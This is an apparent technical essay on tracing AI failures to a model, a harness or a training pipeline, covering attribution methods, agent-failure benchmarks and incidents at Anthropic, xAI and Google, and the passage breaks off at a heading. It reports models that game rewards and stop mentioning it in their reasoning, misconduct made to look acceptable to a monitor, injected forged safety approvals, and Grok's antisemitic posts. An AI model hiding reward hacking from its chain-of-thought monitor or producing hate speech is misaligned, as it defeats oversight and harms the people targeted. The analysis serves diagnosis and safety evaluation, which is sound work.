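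The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over all possible orders:

pipeline's share = (4 + 20) / 2 = 12 points

model's share = (18 + 2) / 2 = 10 points

These shares no longer depend on the order, but only because the average gives half of the interaction to each part (4 + 8 and 2 + 8). A system with no interaction would have the same shares if the new pipeline alone lowered the score by 12 points and the new model alone lowered it by 10. Restoring the old pipeline in that system would raise the score from 70% to 82%, and the engineers would have to restore the old model as well to recover the rest. In the original example, restoring only the old pipeline raises the score to 90%, and restoring only the old model raises it to 88%, so either repair is nearly enough. Engineers who report Shapley shares should therefore report the four scores too.

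Real interactions can be even larger. Zhang and colleagues measured the following success rates on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 software repair tasks.

| | OpenCode harness | Codex CLI harness |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2% | 36.1% |

Switching from OpenCode to Codex CLI halved MiniMax's score. DeepSeek's score rose by 4 points, which may be noise on so few tasks. The two models' score changes differ by about 36 points, and which model scores higher depends on the harness.

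For larger tables, Zhang and colleagues calculate how far each pair departs from what the averages predict:

residual = value for the pair − model's average − harness's average + overall average

In a two-by-two table, this residual is a quarter of the interaction, so it would be −4 points for the new pipeline with the new model in the invented example. The researchers applied the formula to the share of runs that ended normally and produced output the grader could read. For Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI, this share was 17.6 points lower than predicted on SWE-bench-45 and 14.4 points higher on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long inputs. Across six benchmarks, the residual was 0.1 because the positive and negative residuals nearly cancelled out.

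*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) suggests that the model usually matters more than the harness. Scores varied by 16.8 percentage points across twelve models in one harness, but by 4.9 to 7.2 points when the harness changed and the model stayed fixed. However, the study compared only competitive harnesses, and these ranges don't show whether a particular model and harness work badly together. They are more useful for choosing a model than for diagnosing a product failure.

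### Searching many settings automatically

A system with ten parts, each in an old and a new version, has 1,024 combinations, and each additional part doubles that number. *BugDoc* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) presents a program that searches such combinations automatically. In one of the paper's motivating cases, a software company's sales forecasts had dropped sharply. After a long investigation, the company found that an outside data feed had switched from monthly to weekly figures.

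BugDoc's simplest method starts with a failing run and a successful run that differ in every setting. It replaces the failing run's settings one at a time with those of the successful run, testing the system after each change. If the system still fails, the method keeps the replacement. If the system succeeds, the method restores the original setting, because the failure depends on it. The original settings that remain at the end are the suspected cause. Finding them takes only about as many runs as there are settings.

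A small change in the pass mark can change the diagnosis from a joint fault to a single one. In the invented example, suppose that any score below 85% counts as a failure. Restoring only the old pipeline gives 90%, and restoring only the old model gives 88%. Both scores pass, so the method puts each new part back, and the suspected cause is their combination. If the pass mark is 89% instead, the system still fails with the old model, so the suspected cause is the new pipeline alone.

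*Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) shows why old logs are often not enough to find the cause of a failure. In its example, the only failing run used gradient boosting, a learning method, which therefore looked like the cause. But that run was also the only one with version 2.0 of a software library. New runs pointed to the library version instead, because gradient boosting worked with version 1.0 and other methods failed with version 2.0.

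BugDoc assumes that a given combination of settings always succeeds or always fails, which is often untrue of language models. The researchers expect it to help with frequent random failures but don't guarantee that it will. BugDoc defines a root cause as a set of settings with which the system always fails. Removing those settings may not fix the system, because a second cause may remain.

### Testing the parts with altered inputs

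Swap tests require a working version of each part. SETA, Chowdhury and D'Souza's method for systems with several neural networks, requires neither working versions nor correct answers. It uses *metamorphic relations*, properties that should still hold when someone alters the input in a known way. For example, if an engineer adds artificial fog to a photograph, an object detector may miss a signal it found before, but it should not find a new one.

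SETA runs the whole system on the original and the altered picture and compares the outputs of each part. The object detector has to meet three main conditions: it finds no new objects, the labels of the remaining objects stay the same, and each remaining box overlaps its original by more than 0.9 (the area the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together). A part fails if it breaks any of its relations, and the system fails if any part does. SETA then calculates

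failure contribution of a part = failing tests in which that part broke a relation / all failing tests

share of a part = its failure contribution / sum of all failure contributions

In a hypothetical system that fails 100 tests, the detector breaks a relation in 80 of them and a sign reader breaks one in 40, so their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing each contribution by their total gives the detector a share of two thirds and the sign reader a share of one third.

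Chowdhury and D'Souza tested a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. An object detector finds things near the track and passes some of them to five smaller classifiers, one of which reads speed limits. Only two of the five classifiers ran in the experiments. The table gives the published scores for four of the ten alterations.

| Alteration | Object detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
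|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 |

The detector had the highest score for all ten alterations. But the scores do not fit the formula, because shares should add up to 1 and these add up to 1.05 for brightness and about 0.10 for impulse noise. They may be simple failure rates, in which case the ranking could still be informative.

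The detector also had more chances to fail, since it runs on every picture and a classifier runs only when the detector finds the right kind of object. Pakhomov and Nijkamp encountered a similar problem in data on attacks against agents. Responses from online services carried the harmful text in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the test cases, so the first figure doesn't show that those responses are especially dangerous.

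To check SETA, Chowdhury and D'Souza applied it to three image classifiers of known accuracy. Its estimates were within two points of the true figures. It ranked a custom network last, although VGG16 was 0.16 points less accurate. SETA can therefore probably identify a clearly weak part, but not which of two similar parts is weaker.

The first part to deviate is not always the cause, because an earlier part can pass on a slightly wrong value without breaking any of its relations. Suppose fog makes the detector draw a slightly smaller box around a speed sign. The overlap with the original box is 0.92, which passes, but the new box clips the edge of a digit and the classifier reads 80 as 60. The classifier is the first part to break a relation, although the detector caused the error. A part that makes the same mistake on both pictures also passes. SETA tries to reduce this problem by counting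 deviations over many tests, but Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the resulting scores show correlation, not causation. In the speed-sign example, an engineer could check whether the detector caused the error by giving the classifier the original box and running it again.

### Locating the faulty step in an agent's run

Much of the research on agents is about finding which step, or which of several cooperating agents, caused a run to fail. This work began with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems, and each run is labelled with a decisive step and a responsible agent. Usually a language model, called a judge, reads the record of the run and identifies the step. *AgenTracer* reported that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was generally below 10%. Its small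 model, trained on failures that the researchers created or replayed, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. A judge that only reads the record cannot test whether a correction would have had that effect. *Who&When Pro* (2026) provides more reliable labels by replaying a successful run up to a chosen step and then injecting one error. It contains 12,326 failures made this way and, according to *ReCast* (2026), keeps only errors that changed the outcome from success to failure.

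These labels also have a weakness, because the wording of a faulty step can be enough to identify it. Xu and Gao found that a simple classifier located the error in all 311 runs by an agent that plays text games, even though it looked at each step in isolation and could not check it against the rest of the run. On the same runs, GPT-4.1 located the error in 58.8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

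Judges fine-tuned on these runs reached at least 99.7% accuracy. In the original records, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, the fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the two judges without fine-tuning lost at most 9. High accuracy on injected errors may therefore not carry over to a real investigation.

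A second benchmark, AFTraj, includes 55 failures that agents made without interference and 108 injected ones, so the two kinds can be compared directly. The table shows how often each method located the error. The probe is a simple classifier that reads another model's internal activations.

| Failures | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Probe | Classifier that sees one turn at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
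| Natural | 54.5% | 54.5% | 30.9% | 20.0% |
| Injected | 48.1% | 63.9% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| All | 50.3% | 60.7% | 62.0% | 50.3% |

The probe has the best overall score mainly because two thirds of the failures are injected. On natural failures, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-4.1 score well above it. The tasks may explain some of this contrast, since every coding failure in the set is injected and most natural failures come from tool-using agents.

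*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the steps that model judges blame for a failure actually mattered. The researchers took failed runs from 150 software repair tasks, restored the state at successive steps, and restarted the agent from each one to estimate its chance of success. If an agent succeeds in 60% of restarts from just before a step and 58% from just after it, that step hardly mattered, even if it contains an obvious mistake. Judges from different model families chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. The two newest judges also flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. An engineer who fixed every flagged mistake could spend a long time on steps that made no difference.

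*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also reruns the agent. It has the model choose again at one step, measures how the distribution of outcomes changes, and uses Shapley values when several steps act together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its validation covered only two synthetic systems. They argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should support the claim with such a rerun or with a method already validated against reruns. They also want researchers to measure how closely the restored run matches the original, and found no such measurement reported for any earlier method.

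Some failures may have more than one valid attribution, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduced a benchmark that lets experts give several for one failure. If a benchmark accepts only one attribution per failure, it marks a judge wrong for naming another real cause.

Many researchers still assign causes by reading records, which is much cheaper than rerunning agents. For *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate devices, GPT-6 Luna assigned causes to 27,252 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed 399 cases with one particular label and changed the label in 187 of them. Researchers can use such labels to decide which parts to swap first, but the labels are not evidence of what caused an individual failure.

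### Telling harness and environment faults from model faults

Benchmarks that label an agent's steps can exclude the environment as a possible cause of failure. The dataset in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes runs that failed only because of infrastructure errors. That makes sense for studying agents' decisions, but the remaining runs don't test whether a judge can recognise when a broken tool alone caused a failure. Judges also need a record of what the model received at each step, which TraceElephant, another 2026 benchmark, provides.

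AgentChaosBench directly tests the diagnosis of environment faults. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and injected ten types of fault into the tools, the safety checks, the model's context and the messages between agents. They collected 250 faulty runs and 25 normal ones, so each faulty run has a normal counterpart with the same input. The best detector, DeepSeek V4 Pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. It named the right component in 31% and both in 22%.

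Accuracy varied widely with the type of fault. DeepSeek listed an explicit tool error among its three best guesses in 24 of 25 cases, but in only one of 25 cases where the injected fault had forced a safety check to approve a forbidden request. A forged approval looks like a real one to a detector without the policy. Comparison with a normal run helped with faults that change something measurable. It raised the detection of oversized tool responses by 55 points for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, but forged approvals remained just as hard to find. When the researchers repeated the test, 48% of DeepSeek's first guesses changed, although its overall accuracy moved by less than a point.

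Other studies vary the harness and the model separately. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) ran eight harness-model combinations on 100 research tasks and found that the same failure mechanisms recurred across them. A failure that occurs in every combination probably has little to do with any one harness, although the task or the grader could still be at fault.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted failures into groups and counted how many groups each pair of configurations shared. Pairs shared an average of 1 group when three closely related GPT-5.6 models ran in one harness, and 0.5 when one model ran in four harnesses. This suggests that changing the harness altered the kinds of failure more than switching to a sibling model did. But the counts are very small, and one harness timed out in 46% of runs, compared with 12% to 13% for the others. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) also found that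 a new harness often changes the type of failure instead of making all types more or less common. A label such as "incomplete investigation" therefore describes what the agent did without showing whether the model or the harness caused it.

A swap can change only the source of a text and leave its wording the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers moved wrong claims, without rewording them, from the models' own reasoning to messages marked as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often after the move. Since the chat template marks who wrote each message, a template fault could make a model look much worse, or better, at noticing errors.

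Swapping a part can show that it matters without showing why. In *When Agents Fail*, Kimi K2.7 was tested on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work over several days. In the Codex CLI harness, it finished every run normally but scored only 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, it finished 88% of runs normally and scored 70.4. One suspected cause was that the model sometimes planned an action in its reasoning but never sent it. This happened in 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs and 40.5% of the runs in Pi CLI, a third harness with an equally low score. But the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness, so this problem cannot account for the 58-point gap, and the mechanism is still unknown.

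### Cause, repair and responsibility

When replacing a part removes a failure, what caused the failure, what to repair and who is at fault are still separate questions. Engineers may assume that the replaced part and its maintainer are the answers to all three, but each question can have a different answer.

In a test case in *TRACE* (2026), an agent that pays invoices loads an instruction file that allows invoices under $50,000 to go through ordinary accounts payable. The company's current policy sets the limit at $25,000. When a user asks the agent to pay $45,000, it skips the procurement department. It also ignores two fields in its data, one marking the invoice as needing procurement's review and the other marking approval as still pending.

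The failure occurred because the file was out of date and the agent ignored the two fields. Correcting either problem would probably have prevented it. The easiest fix is to change one number in the file, which takes a minute, but the agent may then ignore the same fields the next time a file is wrong. Who is responsible depends on facts that a rerun can't reveal, such as whose job it was to update the file and who decided that an agent could send payments without a further check.

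Engineers often fix a failure by changing a part that was not defective. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) matches weaknesses in a model, such as choosing the wrong tool, with harness changes that compensate for them. A successful change shows that the harness can prevent the failure, not that the harness was faulty. The weakness remains in the model's weights, so the failure can return if the model runs in another harness. Engineers should therefore record the harness change as a condition of the model's test results.

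In the invented example of the 22-point drop, the cause is the combination of the new pipeline and the new model. Restoring the old pipeline is probably the best immediate repair, since it raises the score to 90% and may take only minutes. But if the new pipeline fixed a security hole, the company might prefer to keep it and restore the old model instead, which would raise the score to 88%.

Responsibility for the drop depends on what each side had promised. If the pipeline's contract guaranteed that the model would receive its earlier reasoning, the pipeline's maintainers broke that contract. If the model's developers knew that the new version needed this text and did not document it, they bear more of the blame. If neither side documented anything, whoever released the two parts together without testing the pair is probably most at fault. The Shapley shares of 12 and 10 points would be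 the same in all three cases, so they should not be used to divide the cost of the failure.

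## Tracing a change of behaviour in a live product

Swap tests are easiest when engineers have one failing case and two known versions of each part. In a live product, several changes may reach different users at different times, and the company investigating a failure also has a stake in what it finds.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive and was choosing odd tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. But on 23 April, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three separate changes to the software around the model, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

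| Change | Live | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models whose session had been idle for over an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

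Reasoning effort is a setting that the harness sends with each request to control how long the model reasons. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained the change in a dialog. Anthropic knew about the loss from its tests but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

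Anthropic intended the second change to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Its servers discard their saved computation after a period of inactivity, so they must process the whole conversation again when a user returns. The harness was supposed to drop old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current turn. As the session continued, the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

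The deletions also changed the prompt each time, so the servers could not reuse cached computation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Low cache reuse, which led Gupta and colleagues to the gpt-oss parsing fault, might have exposed this bug too.

The third change was meant to make a new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. Anthropic added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss.

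### Why it looked like a general decline

By Anthropic's account, a user who always chose high effort and never left a session idle should have noticed nothing before 16 April. Someone who kept the default effort and left sessions idle could have been affected by two of the faults at once between 26 March and 7 April. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three faults was active. Pooled, the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline in the model, and at first Anthropic could not easily tell them from normal variation in user feedback. Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the length limit, so anyone who switched to it got a new model and a new prompt at the same time.

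Anthropic's staff did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because many of them used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug harder to find. One changed how the company's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build.

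The bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only after an hour's inactivity, and automated tests are unlikely to include such a long wait. That may also be why a public tracker of Claude Code's performance showed no problem on 6 April, when two of the faults were live. A commenter pointed this out in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*.

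Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletions. Afterwards it gave the faulty code changes to its automated reviewer. When given all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

Engineers found the third cause by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than they had used before release. On one evaluation, the length limit lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because the drop was the same for both models, the release of Opus 4.7 could not explain it.

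If two lines each do the same damage on their own, this method will miss both, because removing either one changes nothing. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops in score by chance. The matching result in two models makes chance less likely here, but Anthropic did not report the number of comparisons or a margin of error. It also described the limit as harmful "in combination with other prompt changes", without naming those changes.

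Nobody has shown how much of the decline each change caused. Nolan cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security problems and completed tasks. That figure and the 3% measure different things, so both could be correct, but the gap between them means that causes Anthropic did not list may also have contributed.

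Anthropic also said it had immediately confirmed that its API, through which other companies' products use the models, was unaffected. It published no measurements to support this. One commenter in the Hacker News thread reported the same decline in Opus 4.6 through GitHub Copilot, which does not run on Claude Code's harness. That is a single impression, but outsiders can test Anthropic's claim by sending saved requests to the API at intervals and comparing the results.

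### The audit of session logs

Some of the most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Her audit covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem before editing the code to editing first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. InfoQ judged that these symptoms closely matched the three causes, but that Anthropic's account did not verify every claim.

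Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team disputed part of the analysis in the Hacker News thread. He said a February update had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen and from locally stored logs without shortening it. An analysis of those logs could then show a decline in reasoning that never happened. This objection applies less to the shift from research to editing, because tool calls remain visible in the logs.

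The audit also estimated that reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny named two changes that would have contributed: a mode introduced on 9 February in which the model decides how long to reason, and the medium default, which Cherny dated to 3 March. Only the first came early enough to explain the February fall, but Anthropic's later account does not list it as a cause. One user in the thread had kept effort on high since the release of Opus 4.6 and still noticed a drop, which the medium default cannot explain. The user reported that turning off the mode introduced in February restored performance to roughly its level before March. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that Anthropic's list of causes may be incomplete.

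Cherny's reply also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic abandoned it as the default the next day.

The audit has weaknesses. A commenter quoted a passage from the report naming Claude Opus 4.6 as its author, so the tool under suspicion had analysed its own logs. Somebody should at least recount the figures by other means. Another commenter suggested that the team's many simultaneous agents had made the codebase harder to work on. If so, the tasks would have changed as well as the tool, and part of the decline would be due to a population change.

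A commenter who identified themselves as the report's author claimed that Anthropic was varying the depth of reasoning with server load, but Anthropic did not confirm this. InfoQ relayed two further complaints from Reddit. Users said that Claude Code handed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which Anthropic did not address in its account. Another user said that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The same user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits and got better results, which InfoQ took as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. Because the script addressed all five habits together, the improvement is weak evidence about the length limit in particular.

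### Grok, July 2025

xAI published a much shorter account of Grok's antisemitic posts. On 8 July 2025, a user asked who would best deal with "anti-white hate", and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references appeared unprompted.

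xAI traced the posts to an update of an upstream code path at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Sixteen hours later would be 3 p.m. on 8 July, a Tuesday, which fits Michigan Public's report that Grok had stopped giving text answers by that afternoon.

xAI's engineers tested the instructions line by line, much as Anthropic's did later, and named three as responsible. One told Grok to reflect a post's tone and context, another described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI's description, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), these lines led Grok to "ignore its core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already drawn out of it, including hate speech in the same thread.

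It is less clear why testing missed this. xAI said the update had unexpectedly brought in the old instructions, so a test that used the intended prompt would not have contained them. Comparing the final text that reached the model with a stored reference copy would probably have revealed them within seconds.

xAI's claim that the update was independent of the language model, which Carscoops also quoted, may well be true of what changed that night. But how readily a model gives up its values when an instruction tells it to be engaging depends on its training, and xAI's own description of the effects concerns exactly that. Musk said something similar on 9 July, when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

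Engineers could settle the matter with a swap test. They would run the saved threads with and without the three lines, on both the Grok model that was live at the time and another company's model, repeating each run many times. If both models praised Hitler only when the lines were present, the prompt would be enough to explain the posts. If the other model refused in both conditions, the posts would have required both the old instructions and Grok's weights, an interaction like the one in the 22-point example. The tests that Engadget reported varied the instructions but did not include a second model.

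xAI called the instructions "deprecated", which suggests that Grok had once run with them. If it did so without praising Hitler, something else must have changed since. One candidate is a separate edit over the 4 July weekend. According to PolitiFact, that edit told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints in the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Running the old instructions with and without that edit, and on an earlier version of the model, would show whether the edit or a change to the model mattered.

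The cause can't be identified from how the episode ended either. xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published a new prompt, and on 9 July Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. Any of these changes could have stopped the posts. Before xAI gave its explanation, the computer scientist Talia Ringer had predicted that a real fix would probably require retraining and that changes to the prompt would be "Band-Aids" (Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*). xAI's first statement had also mentioned training, saying that user reports let it "update the model where training could be improved" (Electrek's *Elon Musk says Grok is coming to Tesla vehicles*, 2025).

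Fourteen senators and two members of the House wrote to Musk on 21 July (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They asked which safety tests xAI completes before updating Grok, whether any of them measure the risk of antisemitism or of promoting violence against Jews, and what xAI does to limit antisemitic material in its training data. They also asked whether earlier tests had shown warning signs, and which checks xAI had added after an incident in May that it blamed on an "unauthorized modification".

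These questions cover both the pipeline and the model, which xAI's explanation did not. But the legislators asked about the update of 4 July, whereas xAI dated the faulty one to the night of 7 July, so the company could have answered accurately without describing how it tested the change it blamed. The legislators also did not ask how another model would have responded to the same instructions.

### A training fault that stays in the weights

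Anthropic and xAI could both undo their changes without retraining a model, which is not possible when the fault is in the training pipeline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied during one training run to the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as well as to its work.

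The shortcuts are a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For instance, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. If the penalty depends partly on what the model writes while reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty if it stops taking the shortcut or stops mentioning it.

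*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46 while the mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

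Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. There the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google said the run was not part of any production model. It was also small, so the figures do not show how large the effect would be in a full-sized training run.

Checks on run-time input would not find such a fault, just as they would not find mislabelled training pictures. Comparing the reference stack with the deployed one would not help either, because both use the affected weights and would produce the same silent hacks. To find the cause, engineers have to compare the model with one trained without the fault, or inspect the training pipeline.

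The second can be cheap. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a similar error in released models, including the Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 that ran in Claude Code. In about 8% of training episodes, the program that assigned the reward had access to the chain of thought. The essay suggests auditing 100 random examples of what that program received. The probability that all 100 would be clean is

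0.92^100 ≈ 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. For rare errors, the essay proposes altering the reasoning in many stored episodes, leaving the rest of each episode the same, and checking whether the reward changes. This tests the training pipeline without running the model at all.

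Commenters disagree about whether Anthropic's error changed its models. The error occurred in tasks such as office work and operating a computer through its screen, where one commenter argued that the reward would depend only on completing the task. Others replied that a grader which reads a stated intention to cheat will naturally mark it down. Another commenter quoted Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8, whose training exposed far less reasoning, performed about the same as Opus 4.7 on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. But the two models differ in other ways, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

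### Evidence to ask for when a company blames the pipeline

xAI and Anthropic each controlled both the pipeline and the model, so blaming the pipeline did not shift responsibility to anyone else. It did suggest a quick repair, and it implied that earlier safety tests of the model still counted. A company therefore has a reason to prefer this explanation whether or not it is the whole truth.

xAI had given similar explanations before. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* (2025), an article from The Verge, recalls that in February 2025 xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee's change when Grok disregarded sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, when Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, the company said that an employee had bypassed code review, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for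 chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. All three explanations may be accurate. But after three such incidents in six months, it is reasonable to ask whether the model follows bad instructions too readily. xAI does not always blame the pipeline, though. When Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering, xAI said that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported.

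Critics suspected instead that Anthropic was presenting deliberate savings as mistakes, which swap tests cannot confirm or rule out because they don't establish motives. Nolan reported widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied that it intentionally degrades its models. Lower reasoning effort does save computation, but the deletion bug made the servers process more text. The bug is therefore unlikely to have been a deliberate saving, although the feature that contained it was meant to reduce costs.

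To investigate the cause, outsiders can start by asking xAI for the complete text that Grok received before, during and after the 16 hours, with times. Replies on X are dated, so archived copies would show whether the antisemitic ones began at 11 p.m. on 7 July or earlier. xAI should also publish how often each of the three lines produced such replies, over how many runs, and the results for a second model. Without results for a second model, xAI's tests support the claim that the prompt contributed but leave open whether the model did too.

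For Claude Code, the most useful addition would be a table comparing scores with each change switched on and off, using the same tasks and model weights. It would include changes that Anthropic considers harmless, such as the reasoning mode of 9 February. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre, interviewed for LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), wants companies to disclose what changed, when, who was affected and how they will prevent a recurrence. Anthropic disclosed all of this and explained why its tests had failed, but about seven weeks after the first change. Jethwa would have preferred notices during the incident, before anyone knew the cause.

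Outside reviewers can examine evidence that is too sensitive to publish. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in training, and it showed a draft of its investigation to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood mostly agreed, and said that OpenAI had added answers to Redwood's most important questions after reading the first version of the review. OpenAI kept the amount of training involved secret for commercial reasons, although it affects how much harm even a weak pressure could do. Redwood found the published case very reasonable for a reader willing to assume the best about OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumes the worst.

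## Running safety evaluations so that pipeline effects can be seen

A safety evaluation checks for behaviour that a developer wants to prevent, such as helping with a crime or deceiving a user. Unlike an engineer investigating a failure, an evaluator can choose conditions in advance that keep a pipeline effect from being mistaken for a property of the model.

### Testing the model, the product or both

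The evaluator can run the model on a reference stack, test the deployed stack, or do both. In a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketing campaign from a phishing scam. If they are right, testing the model alone leaves out much of what protects people.

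Pipeline faults are another reason to test the whole system, because testing on a reference stack would miss them. Grok's antisemitic posts followed a change to its instructions, and the same weights give different results at different providers. Even splitting the same text into different tokens can change whether a model refuses.

The main argument for testing the model separately is that other people run it in pipelines the evaluator never sees. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write a new system prompt and leave out the filters, and a closed model may run in thousands of products through an API. Nobody can test all of these pipelines, but one good test of the weights gives every deployer a starting point.

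The phishing argument also applies less well to agents. It concerns people who misuse a harmless-looking output, whereas an agent may take a harmful action that nobody requested, with the relevant facts in its own context. Some defences outside the model also depend on it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably have missed a model's misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

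Each kind of test supports a different claim.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses on the reference stack | The weights refuse these requests when the surrounding software works as intended | Whether any particular product refuses them |
| Model complies on the reference stack | The weights can produce the harmful answer in a normal setup, so deployers may need other safeguards | Whether a product's safeguards would stop it |
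| Deployed stack refuses | This product refused these requests in this configuration | Whether the model or a filter was responsible, and whether an update would change the result |
| Deployed stack complies | Users can get the harmful answer now | Which part needs repair |

Testing both stacks shows how much their safety differs. Suppose a model answers 40 of 1,000 harmful requests on the reference stack and 4 on the deployed one. The deployed product is fairly safe, probably because of its filters, but a company that downloads the weights should plan for a number closer to 40. If the model instead answers 4 on the reference stack and 40 on the deployed one, something in the deployed stack is making a model that usually refuses comply more often.

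### A paired design

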